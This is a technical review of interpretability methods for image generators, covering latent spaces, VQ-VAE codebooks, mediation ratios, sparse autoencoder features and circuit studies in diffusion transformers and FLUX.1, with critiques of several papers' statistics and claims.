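To repeat the small-VAE analysis in a large generator, researchers need something to sweep, patch or switch off. Most large generators contain a VAE whose latent values could be used this way, but those values serve a different purpose from the ten latent values in a small VAE.

### Latent values tied to places

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models first released in 2022. For a 512×512 picture, its VAE outputs four values at each point of a 64×64 grid, or 16,384 latent values in total.

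A small VAE's decoder begins with a linear layer that spreads each of the ten numbers over the whole picture. Stable Diffusion's decoder is mostly convolutional and keeps the grid, so each value mainly affects the 8×8 block of pixels at its position and the area around it. That block is 1/4,096 of the picture. Raising one value might make a patch of a cat's fur lighter or coarser, but it wouldn't change the cat's position.

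Suppose the cat fills a square 96 pixels wide, or 12×12 positions on the grid. Moving it 16 pixels to the right shifts it by two positions, so the code changes across about 14×12 positions, or 672 values. Moving a cat in another corner of another picture would change a different set of values. No fixed direction in the code would move both cats, because the change needed depends on where each cat is and what it looks like.

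The small-VAE measures would be misleading here. CES would measure the decoder's sensitivity at one position, averaged over images with different content there. Intervention specificity would be high for nearly every value, because changing a value affects only one area of the image. A change spread evenly over 64 pixels has a specificity of 0.24, and one spread over all 262,144 has 0.08. By this measure, a value that brightens a patch would look more specialised than a dimension that changes the lighting of the whole scene.

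### Larger and deeper VAEs

A series of VAEs with more and more latent dimensions could show at what point, if any, a short list of global properties stops describing the code well. Roy and colleagues' models have ten latent dimensions, so they can't show this.

Hierarchical VAEs such as NVAE and VDVAE would be a useful intermediate case between small VAEs and large generators. They sample their latent values in many layers, from coarse grids to fine ones, with each layer depending on those before it. They can learn from photographs and keep the basic VAE objective. In their follow-up, Roy and colleagues say they have not yet investigated whether the link between CES and reconstruction error holds in such models.

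CES would need a new definition for a hierarchical VAE. If a researcher changes a coarse value that affects the angle of a head, the later layers would normally adjust the hair and ears to match. The researcher can let those layers adjust, to measure the full effect of the change, or hold their values fixed to isolate the direct effect, though this gives the decoder a combination of coarse and fine values that it may never have received in training. This choice doesn't arise in a small VAE, where no latent dimension depends on another once the encoder has processed the image.

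### Why a codebook defeats a smooth sweep

CES already has a problem in one small model, the VQ-VAE. Its quantizer replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which has 512 entries in Roy and colleagues' version. Changing the output therefore affects the picture only if a different entry becomes the nearest. Suppose two neighbouring entries have the values 0 and 1 on one dimension and otherwise match. An encoder output of 0.2 on that dimension becomes 0. If a researcher raises it to 0.4, it still becomes 0 and the decoder produces exactly the same picture. At 0.6 it becomes 1, and the picture changes abruptly.

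Roy and colleagues describe VQ-VAE's CES as nearly zero on every dataset. Their figures support this only for dSprites:

| Dataset | CES, standard VAE | CES, VQ-VAE | VQ-VAE relative to standard VAE | VQ-VAE dimensions with CES above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 | 0.17 | 2% | 1 of 10 |
| 3DShapes | 22.85 | 9.42 | 41% | 10 of 10 |
| MPI3D | 4.72 | 1.68 | 36% | 7 of 10 |
| CelebA | 15.86 | 2.27 | 14% | 10 of 10 |
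| SmallNORB | 3.40 | 1.82 | 54% | 10 of 10 |

A sweep from −3 to +3 is fairly large, so it should reach new codebook entries if they are close enough together. VQ-VAE has no KL term to keep its values near a standard normal distribution, so the spacing between entries may vary between datasets. This could explain why CES nearly vanished on dSprites but not on 3DShapes. Comparing the distances between entries in the two models would test this.

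The specificity score failed in the opposite direction. VQ-VAE scored above 200,000 on dSprites, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models. Roy and colleagues attribute this to changes confined to very few pixels. But a change split evenly between two pixels would score only 1.4, so the average must include cases where essentially one pixel changed or none did. In those cases the entropy in the score's denominator is zero, and the score depends only on the small constant the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero.

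Sweeping a latent value doesn't work in generators that build a picture from codebook entries, or image tokens, as the original DALL-E did. Token numbers have no natural order, so token 17 is not a midpoint between tokens 16 and 18. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping one codebook entry for another and measuring the change. This keeps to the model's own codebook but requires many more experiments. With a 32×32 grid of tokens and 8,192 entries, there are about 8.4 million possible single swaps per picture. Each swap would also be tied to one position in the grid, like a latent value in Stable Diffusion.

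### Why every layer in a chain mediates everything

Causal mediation analysis has a different problem in small VAEs, and in this case a larger model may help. The follow-up defines the mediation ratio of layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{MR}(l) = \frac{\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{RE}(l)}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

The total effect (TE) is how far the code moves when the researcher changes the input. The remaining effect (RE) is how far it still moves when the researcher also freezes layer $l$ at its activations for the original input.

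As with patching, no path in a chain bypasses a whole layer. If the researcher changes $x$ in an encoder $\mu = f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$ but freezes the output of $f_2$, then $f_3$ receives the same input as before. RE is therefore 0 and the ratio is 1, whatever the network has learned. Roy and colleagues correctly give this as the reason for the follow-up's uniformly high ratios.

Two of their further conclusions don't follow. They suggest that the convolutional encoders in the extended study avoided the problem because spatial structure lets some information flow outside the sequence, but those encoders are also chains. They also treat finding no ratios outside the range from 0 to 1 as evidence that the encoder behaves almost linearly, but a chain gives a ratio of 1 however nonlinear its layers are.

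#### Shortcuts and attention

Residual connections, the shortcuts that let information bypass a layer, change the calculation. In a simplified case, the first layer adds half of its input to the running total, and the second adds a quarter of its own input. If the original input changes by 1, the total changes by 1.5 after the first layer and by 1.875 after the second.

Freezing the first layer's update leaves an effect of 1.25, so that layer's ratio is 33%. Freezing the second layer's update leaves 1.5, a ratio of 20%. About 53% of the effect bypasses both layers. The three figures add up to more than 100% because the part of the signal that passes through both layers is counted in both ratios. Unlike in a chain, the ratios now depend on what each layer does. The researcher must freeze only the update, because freezing the running total blocks the whole effect again.

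A layer can also have a negative ratio. If its update cancels half of the incoming signal, freezing that update doubles the final effect, and the ratio is −1. The follow-up sets negative ratios to 0, which would make such a layer look inactive. This rule had no effect in the follow-up because no ratio fell outside the range, but it could hide an important component of a residual network.

Attention heads in a transformer add further routes by moving information between tokens, so freezing the activations at one token doesn't remove what other tokens have already received from it. If two heads carry the same information, freezing either one may have little effect. In a diffusion model, the partly denoised image is another route. Even if a researcher freezes a component at step 10, the altered image still carries the change to step 11.

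Roy and colleagues expect networks with shortcuts or attention to have more informative layer profiles, though they haven't tested any.

### Counting the places to patch

These extra routes make patching more informative, but there are also many more places to patch. Qwen-Image's DiT has 60 layers. Suppose that each has 24 attention heads and that the model takes 40 denoising steps, as the standard version of Qwen-Image-2.0 does. Treating each head at each step as a separate site gives

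$$60 \times 24 \times 40 = 57{,}600$$

sites, compared with ten latent dimensions in a small VAE. The head count is an assumption, but halving or doubling it would make little difference to the comparison. Testing every pair of sites would take about 1.7 billion experiments, against 45 for ten dimensions.

The count leaves out the parts of each layer that aren't attention heads, and it treats each head as one unit even though each head acts on thousands of tokens. Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this for Stable Diffusion. Counting the two runs separately doubles the number of sites to 115,200.

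The small VAE also has more than ten sites, including the 8,192 activations just before the latent layer, but its bottleneck lets a researcher cover the whole code with ten sweeps.

Using models that need fewer steps reduces the problem. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), older versions of Stable Diffusion typically need tens of steps, such as 50, whereas SDXL Turbo needs one to four. SDXL Turbo is a distilled model, meaning its developers trained it to imitate a slower one. Much of the work on SAEs in image generators uses distilled models like this. A researcher can also apply the same intervention at every step, which reduces the 57,600 sites to 1,440, but then cannot tell which step mattered.

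### Single units

The simplest replacement for a latent dimension is a single unit, meaning a neuron or channel. Bau and colleagues tested this in *GAN Dissection* (2019) using generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that distinguishes real pictures from generated ones. They changed the activity of individual units in the generator and found some that controlled particular visual features. To identify the units for a concept, they needed segmentation maps, which label the object shown at each pixel, so the method can find units only for concepts that someone has already chosen and labelled.

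*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with SAE features in SDXL Turbo. The model's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it, with shortcuts between the two halves. Surkov and colleagues chose the four of its eleven transformer blocks that seemed to affect the picture most. Each of these four blocks has 51,200 neurons. The SAE for each block had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 were active at any one position.

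Their test, RIEBench, transfers part of one image into another. For example, they generate a pig and a bunny from the same random noise, with prompts that differ only in the animal. A segmentation model marks both animals. They find the features that contribute more to the pig than to the bunny, then generate the bunny again while adding some pig features and subtracting some bunny features inside the marked areas. They score the result by how well it matches the pig prompt and how much it differs from the original picture. The test has 296 image pairs in nine categories of edit, such as changing a colour, pose or background.

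In eight of the nine categories, SAE features gave a better match than neurons for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. Neurons still worked over a good range of edits, so single units remain a candidate, though a weaker one.

The comparison between neurons and SAE features isn't quite even. An SAE feature changes a block's combined update directly, but each block contains ten layers, and a neuron in an early layer can affect the output only through the rest of the block. The researchers also had to rescale and rank neurons differently from features.

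A third method, which used neither neurons nor SAEs, copied the whole update from the pig's area and removed the whole update from the bunny's. Surkov and colleagues found this "highly effective", and the SAE method came closer to its effectiveness as they transferred more features. Much of the transferable information is therefore available without an SAE. The SAE's main advantage is that it lets researchers transfer less of that information at a time.

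### The U-Net bottleneck

The middle of a U-Net, called the bottleneck, looks like a closer match for a VAE's latent layer. Researchers often call its activations "h-space". Surkov and colleagues credit Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) with showing that diffusion models have a semantically meaningful latent space. Later researchers looked for directions in the bottleneck that correspond to properties of the image. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes in its literature review that such studies clarify how the model works but generally don't allow targeted interventions.

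A U-Net's bottleneck is narrow only in its grid size. In SDXL Turbo it has 16×16 positions with 1,280 values each, for a total of 327,680, twenty times the 16,384 values in Stable Diffusion's compressed image. Information can also bypass the bottleneck through the shortcuts between the two halves of the U-Net. The bottleneck therefore doesn't force the U-Net to summarise an image the way ten latent dimensions force a VAE to.

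Surkov and colleagues found that features from SDXL Turbo's bottleneck block were rarely among those selected for an edit, and concluded that the block has little causal impact. That conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. The count measures how much features differ between the two images, and another block, which seems to control composition, also ranked low even though its features had strong visible effects when the researchers applied them by hand. However, they also report that interventions in the bottleneck were less effective, and describe its role as less clearly defined than those of the other three blocks.

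A standard DiT has no equivalent of h-space, the U-Net's bottleneck, because it keeps the same number of tokens from the first layer to the last. Looking for interpretable directions in the bottleneck would therefore not carry over to Qwen-Image or FLUX.2, even if it were the right approach for a U-Net.

### Sparse autoencoder features

SAE features can replace latent dimensions in both kinds of network. To change a feature in SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues add its direction $\mathbf{f}$ to the block's update $\Delta D$ at chosen positions:

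$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and it is zero outside the chosen area. Increasing the strength resembles sweeping a latent dimension, except that the researcher also chooses where in the picture to apply it.

The features carried over between closely related models. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step generation in SDXL Turbo, using 1.5 million prompts, but the SAEs also reconstructed activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in SDXL, which takes 20 steps. After the first few steps, mostly the same features were active from one step to the next. They also edited images with features from an SAE they had trained on FLUX Schnell, a DiT, but they give only examples for that model.

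Guidance complicates the interventions. The model combines its prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and its prediction without it, $\epsilon_u$, into $\epsilon_u + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$. If a feature changes both predictions by $v$, the combined prediction changes only by $v$, because $v$ cancels in the difference. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without. If the network responds linearly, this changes the combined prediction by $(2w-1)v$, or $17v$ at $w = 9$, so a feature's apparent strength depends partly on the guidance setting.

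#### Removing objects and styles

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAE features to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from generating chosen objects or styles. They trained one SAE for objects and another for styles, each on a single block of the U-Net, with activations from all 50 denoising steps. To choose the features for a concept $c$, they scored each feature by its share of all feature activity in images with the concept, minus its share in images without it:

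$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$, and the researchers calculated the score separately at each step. Only a few features had high scores. An average of 1.9 features per object was enough to classify objects accurately at most steps.

They then blocked the selected features during generation and used image classifiers to check the results:

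| Removed | Target no longer recognised | Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

Of the ten methods compared, this one had the best results for styles and the second best for objects. When it blocked an object's features, the classifier failed to recognise the intended style in nearly a quarter of the images, so the blocking evidently changed more than the object. With SalUn, a method that retrains part of the model, the classifier recognised the style in 99.6% of images.

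The intervention also pushes features below zero instead of just switching them off. Cywiński and Deja multiply a selected feature's activation by its average for that concept and by a negative number. With a multiplier of −1, an average of 2 and an activation of 3, the new value is −6. Active features in a standard SAE never take negative values during training, so this has the same weakness as sweeping a latent dimension too far. It is useful to know that pushing against the feature removes the object, but this doesn't show how much of the object the feature normally contributes.

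Object and style vary independently in the researchers' data, as the factors do in dSprites, although the pictures are far richer than white shapes on black. The benchmark combines each of 20 objects with each of 50 styles, and the researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on those objects and styles. The SAE training prompts named every object both without a style and in each of the 50 styles. The results are therefore only limited evidence about features for properties that usually occur together. The method could also remove some concepts that were absent from the SAE's training data, but less accurately.

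Even in this favourable setting, features and concepts didn't match one to one. Randomly chosen features classified objects well above chance, so features outside the selected set also carry information about objects. *SAEmnesia* similarly criticises SAEs trained without labels because they can spread one concept over several features. Its method trains the SAE with concept labels, which should give a closer match. But the match is then weaker evidence about how the generator itself organises information, a difficulty that β-VAE's penalty also raises.

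#### Features in diffusion transformers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic results for DiTs in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of SAE and the treatment of its inputs. They also tested the features from SANA-Sprint on its teacher, the model it learned to imitate.

Their method finds a feature from a text description. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, taking at most one per image, and average the patches' embeddings from a model that represents images and text in the same space. For "red dress", the method can pick the feature whose average best matches the phrase. A variant first subtracts the embedding of "dress" to focus the search on the colour. The researchers then shift the activations inside the dress in that feature's direction, by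 a set fraction of the activations' typical size at that step, and leave the prompt and starting noise unchanged.

The test covers 100 concepts in ten contexts each. For the reference edit, Xu and colleagues added the desired change to the prompt, generated a second image, and used the full difference between its activations and the original image's as the direction. The table shows how much of the reference's improvement a single feature achieved, using the variant that subtracts a description. Disturbance is the perceptual change outside the edited object. The feature averages cover 15 SAEs.

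| Generator | Share of the reference's improvement, best SAE | Share, average SAE | Disturbance, reference | Disturbance, feature average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 79% | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 69% | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| SANA teacher | 86% | 82% | 0.219 | 0.239 |

A single direction can evidently achieve much of a requested change, which is the best evidence here for something like a latent dimension in a DiT. The percentages are on the high side, though, because the researchers tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest score. The published comparison also has no randomly chosen features, and some of those would probably score above zero too if the researchers kept the best result for each. Still, the choice of feature does matter, because subtracting a description raised the average improvement by 40% on SANA-Sprint and 11%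 on Nitro-1-PixArt.

A feature that matches a concept may also affect other things. On SANA-Sprint and its teacher, features from all 15 SAEs disturbed the surroundings more than the reference did. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the dress further but nearly doubled the disturbance elsewhere. Xu and colleagues point out that they choose a feature by the patches that activate it, whereas its side effects depend on what its direction does to the rest of the network. DCI and CES differ in the same way.

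An SAE can also reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still provide few usable features. One SAE on Nitro-1-PixArt captured 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough images for the search method to include them. Failing to find a feature for some property with that SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the generator doesn't represent the property. Subtracting an average from the activations before training generally increased the share of features in use.

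### Position, scale and the missing comparison

These SAE studies test styles, objects, colours, materials and similar properties. None has a test category for moving or resizing an object, although position and scale account for three of the five factors in dSprites. The results therefore show that large generators have directions for many visual properties, but not that these directions match the factors in the VAE studies.

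Position may not have its own feature in these models. Cywiński and Deja treat each grid position as a separate training example and discard its location, and Surkov and colleagues use the same SAE at every position. A feature can then mean "fur" wherever it appears, and the grid positions where it is active show where the fur is. The SAE could still learn a feature for the left side of the picture if the activations contain that information. But to move a cat, a researcher might have to shift a pattern of active features across the grid, much as with the latent values of Stable Diffusion's VAE.

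Researchers could test this with existing tools. They could render one object at known positions and sizes, add noise to the images, run the generator on them and record the SAE features. The DCI calculation works on any list of numbers, so they could apply it once to features averaged over the image and once to features kept separate by grid location. If only the second version predicted the object's position, the grid would encode position as a single latent dimension does in a well-disentangled small VAE. Intervening on the same features would then show whether the generator uses them to place the object.

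Such a test would identify components and their effects, but not the connections between them, which a circuit also requires. Surkov and colleagues say that work on larger diffusion models would benefit from methods that capture how components connect within the network and across denoising steps.

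## Circuits in toy-trained and pretrained image generators

Researchers have looked for circuits in diffusion models trained on toy images and, more recently, in FLUX.1, a pretrained text-to-image generator from Black Forest Labs.

### Synthetic faces and photographs

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) compares how a diffusion model handles toy images and photographs. Roy also led the VAE studies. The diffusion model is a U-Net with 262 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the small VAEs. It generates 64×64 images without text prompts and has attention layers only at its two lowest resolutions. The toy dataset has 2,000 computer-drawn faces with controlled attributes such as glasses, facial hair and expression, and the natural dataset has 2,000 CelebA portraits. Each dataset contains about 25 million pixel values, less than a tenth of the number of parameters,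 so memorisation is a risk.

Roy's main measure is "circuit complexity", which he calculates from the activations $F_l$ of each layer:

$$C_l = \sigma(F_l) \cdot \mathrm{range}(F_l) \cdot \mathrm{sparsity}(F_l)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The formula doesn't include connections between components, so it measures layers rather than circuits. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling them all quadruples the product of the first two terms, even if halving the next layer's weights keeps the output the same.

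He also measured attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly, and the damage from removing layers. The table gives his results. The last column gives each effect size (the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation), recalculated from the published means and spreads.

| Measure | Synthetic faces | CelebA | Published effect size | Recalculated effect size |
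|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit complexity | 0.114 ± 0.007 | 0.116 ± 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Attention entropy | 4.110 ± 0.089 | 4.113 ± 0.092 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Feature hierarchy | 0.028 ± 0.011 | 0.031 ± 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Damage from ablation | 0.643 ± 0.125 | 0.632 ± 0.118 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Roy's published figures don't support his claim that all four differences are statistically significant. With the 100 measurements per condition he reports, the difference in attention entropy would have a p-value of about 0.8, not the published 0.023. If the spreads are standard errors rather than standard deviations, the true effect sizes are even smaller.

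Repeated measurements of one trained model also can't separate the effect of the data from random variation between training runs. When Roy repeated the training with five random seeds, CelebA's complexity ranged from 0.82 to 1.15 times that of the synthetic faces, with a mean of 1.01. He acknowledges that the difference is not robust, but the abstract still refers to "fundamental algorithmic differences".

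Attention entropy differed most between the datasets at $t = 100$, where the image contains little noise, and least at $t = 900$, where it is nearly all noise. Denoising runs from high $t$ to low $t$, so the difference grows during generation, contrary to Roy's conclusion that the two kinds of processing converge as denoising proceeds. This growth is unsurprising, since a mostly noisy image contains little information about which dataset it came from.

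For the ablations, Roy removed the output of one group of layers at a time and measured the increase in squared prediction error. On synthetic faces at $t = 300$, removing the middle layers raised the error by 154%, the last decoder layers by 122%, and the first encoder layers by 24%. Roy attributes the first result to the middle layers being a chokepoint that all information must pass through, but this network, like other U-Nets, has shortcuts that bypass them.

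The ablations show which layers the model relies on, but not what it uses them for. Roy labels individual attention heads as specialists in edges, texture or semantic content, but acknowledges that testing how specialisation relates to importance would require ablating single heads. The most relevant result for comparing toy and natural data may be that ablation did similar damage for drawn and photographed faces (0.643 and 0.632). At this coarse level, the model seems to depend on its layers about equally for both.

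Roy gives three reasons for caution about larger models. The first is practical, because storing activations for every layer and denoising step takes a great deal of memory in a model with billions of parameters. The second is that larger models may spread a function over many redundant components, so the specialisation he reports could result from limited capacity. Finally, large generators can combine objects and transfer styles, which may require mechanisms that his model doesn't have.

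### A toy task for diffusion transformers

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced a circuit down to individual attention heads. They trained DiTs from scratch on 10,000 images of 128×128 pixels, each showing one red and one blue shape on a grey background. The shapes are circles, squares or triangles. Captions such as "red square is above blue circle" describe eight spatial relations, four straight and four diagonal.

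The design follows PixArt, an open family of text-to-image DiTs. Stable Diffusion's VAE compresses each picture, and the DiT divides the result into 64 image tokens. Text reaches these tokens only through cross-attention. Each cross-attention head compares every image token with every word of the caption and gives the token a mixture of information from the words, weighted toward the best matches.

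Wang and colleagues varied the text encoder, which turns each word into a vector. With T5, a pretrained language model, each word's vector depends on the whole caption. They compared T5 with an encoder that gives a word such as "above" the same random vector in every caption, then adds a signal for the word's position. They also tested CLIP, another pretrained encoder, and random vectors without the position signal.

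The four sizes are B (12 layers, 768 values per token), mini (6 layers, 384 values), micro (6 layers, 192 values) and nano (3 layers, 192 values). The table shows how often the generated objects were in the right relation.

| Text encoder | Size | Trained caption format | With "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | B | 84% | 86% |
| Random vectors | mini | 83% | 83% |
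| Random vectors | micro | 49% | 50% |
| Random vectors | nano | 9% | 10% |
| Random vectors, no word order | B | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | B | 81% | 50% |
| T5 | mini | 81% | 49% |
| CLIP | B | 76% | 78% |
| CLIP | mini | 81% | 82% |

The abstract calls the accuracy near-perfect for all models, which overstates even the best models' accuracy. These figures are also based on a lenient criterion, and under the strict one the best model scored 76%.

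The model without word order gave the shapes the right colours in 41.5% of its images. Half of those had the right relation, as expected of a model that can't distinguish "square above circle" from "circle above square".

#### Separate heads for relation and object

In the B model with random vectors, one head in the third layer connects the relation word to the place where the first object will appear. Wang and colleagues call it L2H8, counting both layers and heads from zero. The head computes a score for each image position $p$ and word $w$:

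$$s(p,w) = (W_q e_p)^\top (W_k v_w)$$

Here $e_p$ is the vector that encodes the position, $v_w$ is the word's vector, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned weights. For "above", the scores are highest at the top of the image and fall smoothly towards the bottom. For "below and right", they are the sum of the scores for "below" and "right". The scores work from the first denoising step, when the image is pure noise, because they depend on position and not on the image's content.

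The head then adds a signal to the high-scoring positions, marking them as the place for the first object. Two layers later, in head L4H3, image tokens with this mark attend to the word for the first shape, such as "square", and receive the information needed to draw it. The same head connects the other object to its shape word. L4H3 is most active from step 4 to step 8 of the 14 denoising steps, after L2H8 has set the layout.

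Wang and colleagues tested both heads by ablation. Blocking L2H8's attention to the relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while other heads had negligible effects. Since 33% is close to chance, blocking one head removed nearly all the model's control over the relation. The criterion is so lenient that randomly placed, non-overlapping objects would pass about 30% of the time, averaged over the eight relations. For "above", the first object only has to be more than eight pixels higher than the second, wherever it is horizontally.

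Blocking L4H3's attention to the shape words had a smaller effect, reducing shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, so other components must also carry shape information.

They also tested the connection between the two heads by adding L2H8's output to position vectors and feeding the result directly to L4H3. The marked positions attended to "square", but without L2H8's output there was no clear pattern. The small-VAE circuits lack this kind of evidence that one component uses another's output. However, the test measured attention, not whether the two heads alone could produce a picture.

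#### One word for relation and object

The T5 models use a different circuit. Wang and colleagues blocked the image tokens' attention to one caption word at a time. Blocking the relation word or either colour word had little effect. Blocking the second shape word reduced shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%, and blocking the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by 15%. Blocking the end-of-sentence token disrupted generation altogether.

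This is possible because T5 has already mixed the words. In "red square is above blue circle", its vector for "circle" also contains information about "above" and "square". Wang and colleagues approximated this vector as a sum:

$$v^*_{\text{shape 2}} \approx v_{\text{shape 2}} + v_{\text{colour 2}} + v_{\text{shape 1}} + v_{\text{relation}}$$

The relation accounted for 12% of the variance in T5's vectors and 21% after the DiT's first transformation of them. At that point it was the largest of the four parts, although the four together explained only 53% of the variance. A head in the fourth layer, L3H7, turns the relation part into a gradient across the picture, much as L2H8 does with the relation word.

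To test this, the researchers edited the vector for the second shape word by subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right". The first object moved to the new side, and both objects kept their shapes and colours. The edit shows that the model can use this direction, but tripling the new part takes the vector beyond what T5 normally produces, so a change of normal size might not move the object.

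#### Size, wording and a pretrained model

With random vectors, relation heads appeared in the B, mini and micro models, which span a roughly 32-fold range in the number of transformer weights. Nano had no such head and could hardly do the task. Wang and colleagues trained T5 and CLIP versions only at the two larger sizes. Within this range, changing the text encoder altered the circuit much more than changing the size did, even though the data and task stayed the same.

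The circuits also differ in how they respond to new wording. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the T5 models' relation accuracy to about 50%. In the B model, it also put the first object an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the prompts covered all directions equally. The extra word shifts T5's vector for the second shape partly in the same direction as some of the relations, and L3H7 then produces a distorted gradient. Reversing the sentence or replacing a colour word with a synonym also reduced accuracy sharply.

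Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the model reading both the relation and the object from one word. Their CLIP results suggest this is only part of the explanation. The mini model with CLIP also depends mainly on the second shape word, and blocking its two relation heads together pushed accuracy towards chance, but adding "the" did not hurt its performance. Relying on one word seems to make a model fragile only if the text encoder shifts that word's vector in an unhelpful direction.

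Wang and colleagues ran a limited check on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model. It was poor at spatial relations, with meaningful accuracy on only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. By blocking words in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", they found that most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. They consider this consistent with their toy models, but it doesn't fit either toy circuit neatly, because the relation word carries nearly all the spatial information with random vectors and almost none with T5. Their screening method also identified three likely relation heads from PixArt-Sigma's weights, but showing that the model uses them would require ablations like those in the toy models.

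### Tracing features through FLUX.1

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced connections between features inside FLUX.1 [schnell], a pretrained generator that makes a picture in four steps. They review earlier methods that score each component's contribution to a concept or find directions in cross-attention that carry it. Those methods can locate a concept but can't show how the network builds it from earlier features.

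FLUX.1 is a multimodal DiT, which means text and image tokens influence each other inside the network. The first 19 of its 57 blocks process text and image tokens in separate streams, which have their own weights and exchange information through a shared attention layer. The other 38 use the same weights for both kinds of token. Mazur and colleagues traced the first 16 blocks.

#### Transcoders

After its attention layer, each of these blocks has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) for each stream, which processes every token separately. An SAE can describe the activations at one point, but it doesn't show how the MLP turned earlier features into later ones. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$, computes a long list of mostly inactive features $z$, and uses them to predict the MLP's output $\hat{y}$:

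$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$\tilde{x}$ is the input adjusted for the denoising step, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalises both prediction error and the total activity of the features.

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the 16 blocks. Each has 49,152 features and about 304 million parameters, so a single transcoder is larger than Roy's whole diffusion model. In the three blocks compared, transcoders predicted MLP outputs as accurately as SAEs reconstructed them, or slightly more accurately, with the same number of active features.

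#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains the activity of one target feature, at one position and one denoising step, for one prompt. To build it, the researchers first run the model and store its internal values. They then replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error, so the output stays the same. They also fix the attention weights and part of the normalisation at their stored values. With these fixed, an earlier feature's contribution to the target is

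$$A = z \cdot w,$$

where $z$ is the earlier feature's activation and $w$ is the strength of its connection to the target. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.5 lowers the target's input by 1.5. Apart from a constant, the contributions from features, errors and the model's initial inputs add up to the target's total input.

The researchers repeat the calculation for the most influential earlier features, up to 1,000 times per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. They then combine the positions where the same feature is active and remove weak connections. A typical graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections, so a person has to group the nodes and propose an explanation. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies.

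Text's influence in the graphs falls sharply during generation. Averaged over 20 image features, text accounted for 90% of the attribution at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" had less effect later too, removing the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. Wang and colleagues' relation head is also active from the start, so text seems to set the layout early in both models. This similarity may be due more to denoising than to a shared circuit, because there is almost no image to draw on at the first step.

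#### Position in the text stream

The location experiments are closest to the VAE studies. For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for an image feature that responds to red contains text features for "left". When the prompt swaps the two objects, features for "right" replace them. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable location features in the image stream, which supports the idea that an image generator can represent position by where features are active, without a separate feature for position.

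The location features are active on the object's words as well as on the word "left", which resembles the T5 circuit in the toy DiTs. FLUX.1 also uses a T5 encoder, but its own attention layers could have mixed information between the words too.

To move the red object to the right, the researchers multiplied the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10. The object ended up in the right half of 85% of images, compared with 39% when they only multiplied the "left" features by −10. Reversing the signs did not change 97.5% of compositions, as expected, because the object was already on the left.

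The control is much cruder than sweeping a latent dimension. Multipliers of 3 and −3 moved almost nothing, while 30 and −30 made most of the images unrecognisable. As in Cywiński and Deja's experiments, the negative multipliers also give features values they never have in normal use.

#### Other interventions

For ten experiments, Mazur and colleagues asked people to label the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The table gives some of the results.

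| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress features for things associated with a baseball bat, such as "glove" | Keeps the bat's shape but loses its identity in 87.5% of images | 27.1% when suppressing the features for the bat itself |
| Suppress dog features and reverse a feature that inhibits cat features | Turns the dog into a cat in 36.1% | 2.8% with dog features alone, at a higher strength |
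| Amplify "five" when the prompt asks for five objects | 6.4 objects on average | 5.3 without the intervention |
| Amplify features for emptiness in "a room without a cat" | No cat in 12.5% | 8.75% without the intervention |

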